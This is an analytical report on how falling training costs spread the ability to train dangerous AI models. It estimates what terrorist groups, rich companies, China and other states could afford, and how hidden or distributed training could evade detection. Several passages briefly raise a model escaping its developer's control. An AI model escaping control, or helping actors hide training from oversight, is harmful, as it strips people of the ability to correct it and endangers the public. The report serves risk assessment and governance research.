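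The estimates lead to waiting times that differ by only about three years, although the estimates themselves look very far apart. The table shows how long it would take for the cost of training a model of a given capability to fall from $500 million today, a little less than the estimates for Grok 4, to $5 million. One column keeps chip prices constant, and the other adds the 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

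| Yearly fall in compute | Source of the rate | Years, chip prices constant | Years, chips also improving |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 3 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 16 times | Scher, median | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.0 |

If the true rate were only a factor of 2 a year, the bottom of Ho's range, the wait at constant chip prices would be 6.6 years. Otherwise, the wait would be roughly one to four years. A government that needs five years to prepare would be late under any of the rates in the table.

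### A forecast from 2024

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for CNAS, Scharre (2024) projected that the cost of any given capability would fall roughly a thousandfold in five years. Enough time has passed to test part of that forecast. He assumed that better methods halve compute requirements every 8.4 months and that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. Over five years, methods would then cut the cost about 140-fold and chips about 5-fold, or about 740-fold together. Because most of the fall comes from methods, Scharre expects developers without access to new chips to trail the frontier by only two or three years, as long as they can learn the new methods.

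He applied the projection to GPT-4. Matching a model that cost $50 million to train in 2022 would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. DeepSeek-V3 fits the 2024 figure fairly well. Its final training run cost $5.6 million at the end of that year, and it performed nearly as well as American models that had already surpassed the original GPT-4.

Scher's data allow a rough check of the second step, because GPT-4 was the first model in them to score above 20 on the index. The compute needed for that score fell by a factor of 8.6 a year, or about 150-fold between March 2023 and July 2025. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so reaching the same score in July 2025 took around 1.3 × 10²³. That much compute would cost slightly less than $200,000 at the chip speed and $2 rent assumed earlier for Grok 4.

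By this measure, the price fell even faster than Scharre projected. But the measure overstates the fall, because the recent models owe part of their scores to reasoning, which uses more compute for each answer. Some may also have learned from larger models, and their developers may have trained them with these tests in mind. A small model with GPT-4's score may not have GPT-4's breadth of knowledge.

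The part of Scharre's forecast that matters most for catastrophic risk has yet to be tested. He projected that a frontier training run would cost $1.5 billion in 2026 and that an equivalent run would cost $30 million by 2029 and $2 million by 2031. Scher's forecast can be tested sooner. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index he used, after training with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would reach 65 using about a twentieth of that compute. His 80% range was from a 200th to a half. The index's publisher sometimes changes its tests, so a fair check has to use the version on which he based the forecast.

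### What the arithmetic leaves out

A price of $5 million covers only the final training run. If that run takes the share of computing costs that Denain and Wu found, the computing for the whole programme would cost $22 million to $52 million, before salaries. A group that copies a published training method needs fewer experiments than the company that invented it, but it still needs staff who can run training at that scale. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model.

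In their simple model, every developer also has equal access to better methods, though leading companies now publish much less about their AI models than they used to. Scharre accepts that this could slow the spread, but he expects some information to leak and outside researchers to keep improving methods with smaller models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* also concludes that no advance stays secret forever.

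Data may remain an obstacle for longer. Ho argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is probably better data, including carefully filtered text, synthetic examples and tasks for reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and a newcomer cannot obtain the results by reading a paper. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate a stronger one, partly avoids this problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the compute. But somebody has to train the stronger model first and let others use it, so distillation helps followers approach the frontier but not pass it.

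Some efficiency gains appear only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses experiments to compare the LSTM, an older language model design, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP implies a total gain of over 20,000 times, nearly all of it from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. That figure is speculative because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

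If the pattern holds, developers with very small budgets gain much less from better methods than the headline rates suggest. This is a stronger reason to doubt that a catastrophic model will soon be trainable on a home computer than to doubt the $5 million example. At the speed and rent used above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well beyond 10²³, so a run of that size would already get most of the gains in the study. Dependence on scale would hold back a small company only if newer methods helped solely in much larger runs.

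Together, these omissions probably add years for a newcomer but much less time for an established developer such as MiniMax or Z.ai, which already has staff, data and working methods. The ability to train a given model is therefore likely to spread first among companies and governments.

### Fixed danger and relative danger

As the price of a capability falls, more people can get it, but how much harm they can do with it also depends on what everyone else has. Some harms become possible once an attacker reaches a fixed level of ability, while others require the attacker to outmatch defenders who are improving too.

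Help with making a known pathogen is the clearest case of a danger that stays fixed as AI advances, because a non-expert needs the same knowledge even after OpenAI or Anthropic builds a better model. Once one model can supply that knowledge, so can every later model of equal ability, and the access effect determines how many groups can train one. Leading developers can use better models to develop treatments or detect outbreaks, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this is always enough. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. However, an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, even if training became cheaper.

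The same argument already applies to lesser harms. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, compared more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the model size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He estimates that consumer hardware can run the models needed for most of the disinformation, voice-cloning and phishing campaigns he studied. His figures are for running models, not training them, and these harms are far from catastrophic, but his findings show that a capability can become cheap enough to misuse while the best models remain very expensive.

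Hacking well-maintained systems is closer to a relative danger, because success depends partly on how the attacker's model compares with the defenders'. Suppose that a model which could break into most company networks in 2026 becomes cheap to train in 2029. It may achieve little if defenders have spent those three years using better models to find and repair the flaws it relies on. The performance effect then works against the access effect, since the improvements that let an attacker train a model as capable as last year's best also give defenders more capable models. Large companies have more compute for running models too, so they can search for flaws on a scale that a small group cannot match. Even OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to well-defended targets, which may become harder to attack.

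The offset fails wherever defenders do not install the repairs. Hospitals, water utilities and factories may run old software for years because replacing it is expensive or would interrupt service. An old model remains as useful for attacking them as it was when new. Even on well-maintained systems, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. The defensive advantage also depends on leaders sharing their best models with the people who protect critical systems, and on those people having the time and money to act.

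Loss of control has elements of both. Whether a developer can control its own model depends on the model's abilities and the developer's care, and someone else's stronger model does not make a careless developer safer. As costs fall, more developers could lose control of a model through carelessness. How far the harm spreads after a model escapes is partly relative, because stronger systems might detect and contain it if they are themselves under control.

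Better measurements could settle much of this. For biological help, researchers could run the same expert-designed tests every year and record the smallest training run that produces a passing model, instead of inferring the trend from general scores. If that size fell rapidly, it would confirm that the access effect applies to the capability that matters. For cyberattacks, they could test a model that was at the frontier a year or two ago against current systems, both freshly patched and neglected. If it still succeeds about as often as it did when new, defenders have not kept up, and the falling price of such a model is itself a danger.

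## Whether a terrorist or criminal group could assemble the means

Most terrorist attacks cost very little. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects figures, in 2026 dollars, on what violent and criminal groups have spent. Nearly all of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000. Campaigns by Conti, a ransomware gang that locked companies' files and demanded payment, cost between $1 million and $10 million to run. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, spent the largest sum, roughly $69 million, on producing the nerve agent sarin.

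The richest groups have taken in far more than these operations cost. Researchers at King's College London estimated that the Islamic State, which then ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria, took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and at most $870 million in 2016. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted more than $1 billion in ransomware payments in 2023, though many gangs shared that money. Estimates from around 2010 put Mexican drug traffickers' earnings from sales to the United States at between less than $7 billion and $29 billion a year. None of these groups publishes accounts, and most of the income goes to fighters, bribes, suppliers and leaders.

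The table converts such sums into training compute at the chip speed and $2 hourly rent used earlier for Grok 4.

| Sum | Comparable spending | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with known models | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| $0.9 million | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 6 × 10²³ | A thirtieth of GPT-4 | 2 days |
| $10 million | Upper end for a Conti campaign | 7 × 10²⁴ | A third of GPT-4 | 21 days |
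| $69 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 times GPT-4 | 144 days |
| $100 million | About a ninth of the Islamic State's 2016 income | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 times GPT-4 | 208 days |
| $1 billion | About half of its 2014 income | 7 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 times Grok 4 | 5.7 years |

Cost alone would therefore not stop the richest groups from training a model as capable as older ones. Better training methods also reduce the compute they would need. DeepSeek-V3 did better on tests than the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute.

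The table overstates the computing available for a model, because it counts the whole sum as going into a single successful run. If final runs took the share of research computing that Denain and Wu found, a group that spent $100 million on computing would have 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the final run, less than the 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4. But if the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling about tenfold a year, this correction delays a group by a year or less. Whether such groups stay excluded depends mainly on things that are harder to buy than computing.

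### Chips and a place to run them

A customer can get the $2 rate only if a cloud provider accepts them. A provider that rents out 50 million chip-hours at that rate receives $100 million, so it has good commercial reasons to find out who is paying. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its hardware, warns that abuse involving several providers is hard to detect unless they share information.

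A group that cannot rent chips would have to buy them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a price of about $50,000 for an H100 chip installed in a working cluster, so $100 million would buy 2,000 of them. Running continuously for a year, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a third of the computing the same money would rent. The group would also have to pay for electricity, a building and staff.

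The group would also be buying from a very concentrated industry. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce an international AI agreement, reports that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is far more than the 2,000 chips in the example, so public records could not rule out a small hidden cluster. But a manufacturer or an intelligence agency may know who has a chip that public research has not traced.

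Governments have more ways to get chips than terrorist or criminal groups do. A state can buy them openly through its ministries and companies, order domestic cloud providers to give it priority, or take over computing capacity on its territory. It does not have to hide these efforts from its own police, though export controls can make them slower and more expensive.

The group would also need a site for the chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres of this size or larger are usually visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like an ordinary commercial building. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

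To finish a run the size of Grok 4's within a year, a group would need about 40,000 chips, well above this boundary. The $10 million run in the table would take 1,000 chips about seven months, at a site that would be hard to identify from above. Satellite detection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a group could secretly train a frontier model, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could train a model that matches the frontier of several years ago.

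Deliberate concealment makes detection less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide. States have the advantage here too, because they control territory, can close their airspace and can produce their own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and notes that some aircraft carrier reactors generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might be able to power a large site covertly.

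Even a government would find it hard to hide the largest sites. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and satellites can see its power lines and waste heat. But a government can often keep running a site after others discover it. Other countries may protest, impose sanctions or, at great risk, attack the site. Police who find a criminal group's data centre can seize it. The Islamic State was between a government and a criminal group, since it governed territory at its peak, but its enemies bombed its oil installations and drove it out of its main cities within about three years.

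### People and uninterrupted time

Developing GPT-4 took roughly fifty full-time researchers. A team of about that size would cost $17.5 million a year at the salaries that leading American companies pay junior scientists. Some criminal groups could afford that, but they would struggle to persuade researchers to join. People who know how to train large models have legal, well-paid alternatives, and a criminal employer cannot advertise, check references openly or offer shares that could later be sold on a stock exchange.

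Every recruit is a possible informant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks and whistleblowers as a highly feasible way of finding secret AI projects. The internal chats of Conti, a ransomware gang, leaked in 2022, shortly after the gang declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A state can recruit through universities and the army, pay regular salaries and imprison people who reveal secrets. State projects also leak, but a leak does not usually end them.

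Zhang sorts threatening groups into five levels of organisation. Only the highest, with at least a hundred members and a formal way of keeping knowledge when people leave, has what sustained frontier research requires. Some cartels and armed movements are much larger, but their members have other skills.

Training also needs long periods in which little goes wrong. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Meta could save its progress, replace faulty machines and restart. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 1,000 chips would stop about once every two days. A small, competent team could cope with that, so hardware faults are a serious obstacle mainly for very large runs.

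Arrests, raids and internal disputes are harder to recover from. In 272 American terrorism cases where researchers could establish the timing, a fifth of the plots took ten days or less to plan and 98% took less than three years. A group that had to find staff, obtain chips and run failed experiments before training its model would probably be near the long end of that range, whereas a government can keep funding a project through a decade of failure.

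### Aum Shinrikyo

Nobody has documented a terrorist group attempting to train a frontier model, so the closest evidence comes from other technically demanding projects. The best-documented is Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme. Shoko Asahara founded the sect in Japan in the 1980s and preached that a catastrophic war was coming. He attracted thousands of followers, including graduates in chemistry, biology, physics and medicine, and the sect accumulated property and businesses. It was registered as a religious organisation, which made the police cautious about investigating it. Few violent groups have combined so much money, so many educated members and so much freedom from police interference.

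From about 1990, the sect pursued both biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths, but it produced sarin and used it to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Asahara had wanted weapons on a scale that could bring down the government, but the sect never got the plant it was building for mass production to work as planned. Police raided the sect's sites within days of the Tokyo attack and ended the programme.

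The sect had enough money, but Asahara gave important work to trusted disciples rather than to the most qualified people, changed priorities often, and kept the programme secret from most of his followers. His scientists had good degrees but little experience of making weapons. Zhang cites research that treats the tacit knowledge gained from such experience, which people cannot easily write down, as a binding constraint on weapons programmes.

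Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme is an imperfect comparison for AI training. Training methods are much easier to find in public than weapons methods, and a failed training run does not poison the people doing it. Aum is also a single case, and it did kill people with a weapon that no terrorist group had used on that scale before. The case is still relevant to AI because wealth and university degrees did not make Aum an effective research organisation, even with about five years to work and unusual legal protection.

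AI might now supply the expertise that the sect lacked. *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, argues that many attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, and that better access to information could help with both. AI could also help train models, as GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in self-improvement suggests. A team with such an assistant needs fewer specialists than the team that built GPT-4 did.

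This is a good reason to expect the shortage of researchers to become less of a barrier. But a group with an AI assistant would still need chips, electricity and a safe place to work, and a member could still go to the police. A group that already has a model able to do the work of a frontier research team also has little reason to train another, because that model may be dangerous enough for its purposes. The terrorist uses of AI that Breaking Defense lists, including propaganda and help with designing explosives, all involve models that somebody else trained.

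### Training over the internet

A group might avoid needing one large site by spreading the work over many small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies linking several of their own data centres and volunteers pooling their computers over the internet. The company version is mainly a way around power shortages in any one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which is far beyond any terrorist group. The volunteer version, however, might open training to people without a data centre.

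The main technical problem with decentralized training is slow communication. In ordinary training, chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every batch of examples. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take 5,000 years. Researchers have greatly reduced the traffic by letting each site work alone for up to several hundred steps before it shares a compressed summary of what changed. This makes the model somewhat worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. In one set of experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites suggests that a run would need six times as much compute as a centralized one to get the same result.

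Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they believe is the largest run of this kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn cryptocurrency for useful contributions. The model has 72 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, scoring slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge and lower on some tests of common sense. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so a home computer would not have been enough.

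Avraham and colleagues did use mostly consumer graphics chips for Pluralis-8B, which they trained over 40 days in a network of 330 contributed machines. The system achieved 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster of H100s. The model was much smaller, with 8.6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. By the usual approximation,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 8.6 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

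Rahman puts Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 18 times as much. That is still only a fortieth of GPT-4's compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's. 0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, disputes the record and says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. Its evidence is a press release and a research paper, and it has promised to retrain the model in a public run that others can verify. Having more parameters would not by itself show that the model took more compute to train, because compute also depends on the number of tokens.

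Epoch AI found that the compute used to train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up with the frontier after about five and a half years. The runs of 2026 do not clearly continue the trend, because Covenant-72B falls within the range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP that Epoch AI had already given for the largest runs up to December 2025.

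How much further training over the internet can grow depends on how many chips people will contribute. Epoch AI uses two existing networks for comparison. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to study proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of the same value could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Internet training could therefore use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than it does now, but Epoch AI thinks it unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

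Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulates a developer that owns all its hardware and wants to avoid regulation. In his simulation, which allows up to two years for training, a distributed run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about $31 million of equipment, roughly three times as much as at a single site. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs $3.8 billion because coordination becomes much less efficient, and the resulting model would only be as good as one trained centrally with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The simulation extrapolates far beyond the experiments it is based on, so the larger figure is particularly uncertain.

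Distributed training would let a terrorist group avoid having a visible site, but it would make several other problems worse. It needs more chips in total, and a group that owned them all would have to guard more places and trust more people. If the group relied on volunteers instead, it would have to lie about its purpose to hundreds of strangers who can see how the run is going. It might not even get the model. In the Agora system behind Pluralis-8B, each participant holds only one part of the model, and no single party ever has the full weights. Other projects publish their weights, so a group could get the model without taking part.

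Distributed training matters more for regulation than for today's terrorist groups. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if it keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade. This would most likely benefit a capable developer that has money and staff and wants to avoid inspection.

### Rich individuals and rogue companies

Such a developer could be a company whose owner is reckless or malicious. Elon Musk's xAI built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that originally drew 350 megawatts, and trained frontier models within a few years of its founding. Musk's case shows that one very rich person can bring together the money, chips and researchers if he works in the open, though it is not evidence of bad intent.

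Almost everything that holds back a terrorist group comes from having to hide. A registered company can openly rent chips, sign a power contract, advertise for staff and tell investors that it is building a useful product. Its early activities would look the same whether or not its owner meant well. As MiniMax and Z.ai show, it would not need the budget of a frontier developer.

The remaining barriers are employees and the law. An owner who wanted to cause mass casualties would have to hide that aim from the dozens of people building the model, or find dozens who shared it. Laws on frontier AI help only if somebody enforces them. California requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to be transparent about catastrophic risk and report incidents, but the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, far less than such a training run costs. Governments can also use general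 criminal law or close a company if they learn of the danger in time.

A careless company is a more plausible danger than one that intends mass harm. It could train a model that escapes its control, or release one without adequate tests, while its staff believed they were doing ordinary commercial work. This risk remains even if terrorist and criminal groups lack the means to train such a model. If a government protects the company or ignores what it is doing, the case becomes hard to distinguish from a state programme.

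### What would change the verdict

As of late 2026, a terrorist or criminal group is very unlikely to be able to train a model near the frontier. The richest groups could pay to train a model as capable as earlier frontier models, and their main obstacles would be finding competent people and avoiding discovery while the project continued. This supports the view that only a few developers can reach the frontier, but not the view that the cost of training is a lasting defence.

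The most important new evidence would be about how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. If a model trained with 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP could give a non-expert serious help with a biological weapon, a hidden cluster of a thousand chips would be enough to train one, and satellites would be of little use in finding the cluster.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the internet that matched a centrally trained model would weaken the argument that relies on training sites being visible. It would matter even more if a few ordinary programmers could reproduce a recent model from scratch, with AI agents doing most of the specialist work. That would greatly reduce the need for skilled staff, which at present probably keeps such groups out more than a lack of money does.

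There is also no publicly known case of police or intelligence agencies finding a criminal group that had bought large numbers of chips or hired people to train large models. This is only moderately reassuring, because a group has little reason to train its own model while it can use someone else's. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* therefore looks for the causes of a future attack in mistakes by the developers, distributors and governments that control access to existing models.

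## Which governments could train one

A government does not have to hide its staff, chips and electricity use from the police, so it avoids most of the obstacles that would stop a terrorist group. But it needs far more AI chips than most states own. Governments therefore vary widely in what they could train. Chinese companies already release models close to the frontier, while North Korea has no known large model.

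### China

China's AI developers include large technology companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If the Chinese government wanted its own frontier model, it would probably start with these companies and their staff.

Estimates of the American lead over China in computing power conflict. Epoch AI calculates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which is a sevenfold American advantage. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the advantage at roughly sixteenfold. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes the same figure to the Institute for Progress, an American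 think tank, but says it refers to training compute. Part of the difference may therefore come from how each country uses its chips. Chinese companies may also use chips outside China. Moonshot's accusers claim that it trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand, an accusation China's embassy calls entirely unfounded.

Smuggling makes China's supply of AI chips harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's supply, which implies a total equivalent to roughly 2 million H100s.

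That is enough in principle for a frontier run. At the speed assumed earlier for Grok 4, a quarter of those chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 145 days. But the chips are of different makes, sit in many different places, and belong to competing companies that need them to serve customers and run experiments. The government could force these companies to pool their chips, though this would slow all their other work.

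China's own chips are a weak substitute for Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. The data centre cost about $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, which Epoch AI put at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. It would need about six months for a training run the size of Grok 4's if its chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's.

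Huawei is currently most short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more. But it also expects the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives Nvidia a 99-fold advantage in computing power, so Huawei's output could be only about 1% of Nvidia's. Huawei plans to stack its circuits vertically to make faster chips, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030.

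Software is another weakness of Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes their programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question. If the claim is true, China can already train a very large model without American chips, though not necessarily one at the frontier.

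American export policy could change this position quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese developers are also short of money. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, and their main Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. Kyle Chan testified to the US Congress in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups lack computing power partly because of limited capital, alongside export controls.

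Staff and electricity are smaller problems. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but she doubts that this helps much, because power cannot replace missing chips. She also reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China does not need all of them back to train a large model. DeepSeek has trained large models, and at the end of 2025 it had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

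### How far the Chinese models trail

Most analysts who measure the gap in months put it at four to nine. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours gives a recent figure of six and a half months. Epoch AI puts the lag of the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, at four months on average since January 2026. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months as Washington tightened its controls.

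Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but American sources have published similar numbers. Heffernan cites Stanford University's figure of 2.7% for March, when the best American model scored 1,503 on the LMArena leaderboard and the best Chinese model scored 1,464.

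The leaderboard percentage has little meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Only the difference of 39 points affects the expected result of a vote:

chance that voters prefer the American model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56%

Adding 1,000 points to both scores would leave this chance unchanged but cut the percentage gap to 1.6%. A model could therefore trail by only a few per cent on a leaderboard and still be six months behind.

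How close Chinese models appear to American ones also depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts the results that Moonshot itself published on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model. It also reports a test in which seven models built an online coffee shop, and most of them made every function work. The price was $11.91 for Kimi K3 and $48.99 for Fable 5. Because most of the models completed the task, the test can be used to compare their prices but doesn't show which is most capable.

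Open models tend to trail closed ones by more on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap is also larger in hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government assessment that tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, running code of the attacker's choice, but the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what ordinary customers could do with them.

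Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the computing power, so they might be expected to trail by more than six months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, a sixteenfold disadvantage should put them 1.2 years behind. The Institute for Progress reached a similar figure of 13 months, according to Heffernan, and estimates that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. Anthropic argues that stricter controls on chips and distillation could extend the American lead to 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit from such controls, but the Institute for Progress's estimate makes the lower end of Anthropic's range plausible.

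### Rich states without a frontier developer

Outside the United States and China, governments are spending heavily on AI but producing models well below the frontier. The CNAS Sovereign AI Index tracks 184 projects, and *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 67 countries with at least one. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine money already spent with budgets and announced plans, so they overstate what governments have built.

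The table separates commitments from capacity that is running. The machines are examples and do not show a country's total.

| State | Money committed | Capacity running | Notable models | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | More than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Abu Dhabi cloud | Falcon | Chips, cloud operator, American export conditions |
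| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned | Not established; the target is 2,200 megawatts | Arabic-language models such as ALLaM | Chips and American rules on their use |
| European Union | Target of €200 billion | About 24,000 Nvidia chips in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer | Mistral's models | Chips |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030 | 6,128 H200s in the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer | Japanese-language models such as PLaMo | AI chips |
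| South Korea | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) in the 2026 budget | 1,536 H200s used to train one model | A.X K1 | AI chips |
| India | About $1.25 billion for its national AI mission | About 38,000 chips at private providers | Sarvam, Param2 | Chips and much of the capital |

The figures for the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the European Union's budget come mainly from Woodward and Rogoyski, and those for the Abu Dhabi and South Korean chips from CNAS. The Japanese, South Korean and Indian budgets, India's chip count and the sizes of the two supercomputers are official figures.

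Governments are planning much larger sites. The Emirates have an agreement with the United States for a 5-gigawatt campus, and the European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. But most of these projects would depend on American suppliers. More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. The United States could therefore block or delay many of these programmes by withholding chips.

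Most governments adapt an open-weight model, usually one from Meta, to their own language and data instead of trying to train a competitive model. CNAS reports that about 40% of national model projects now train from scratch, but about two-thirds of the resulting models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and all of them are far behind the frontier.

South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger exceptions. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch with government support, using 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips for about 73 days. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens:

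training compute ≈ 6 × 33 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a tenth of GPT-4's compute and a 250th of Grok 4's. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $4.5 million. It is similar in size and cost to DeepSeek-V3, which came out a year earlier.

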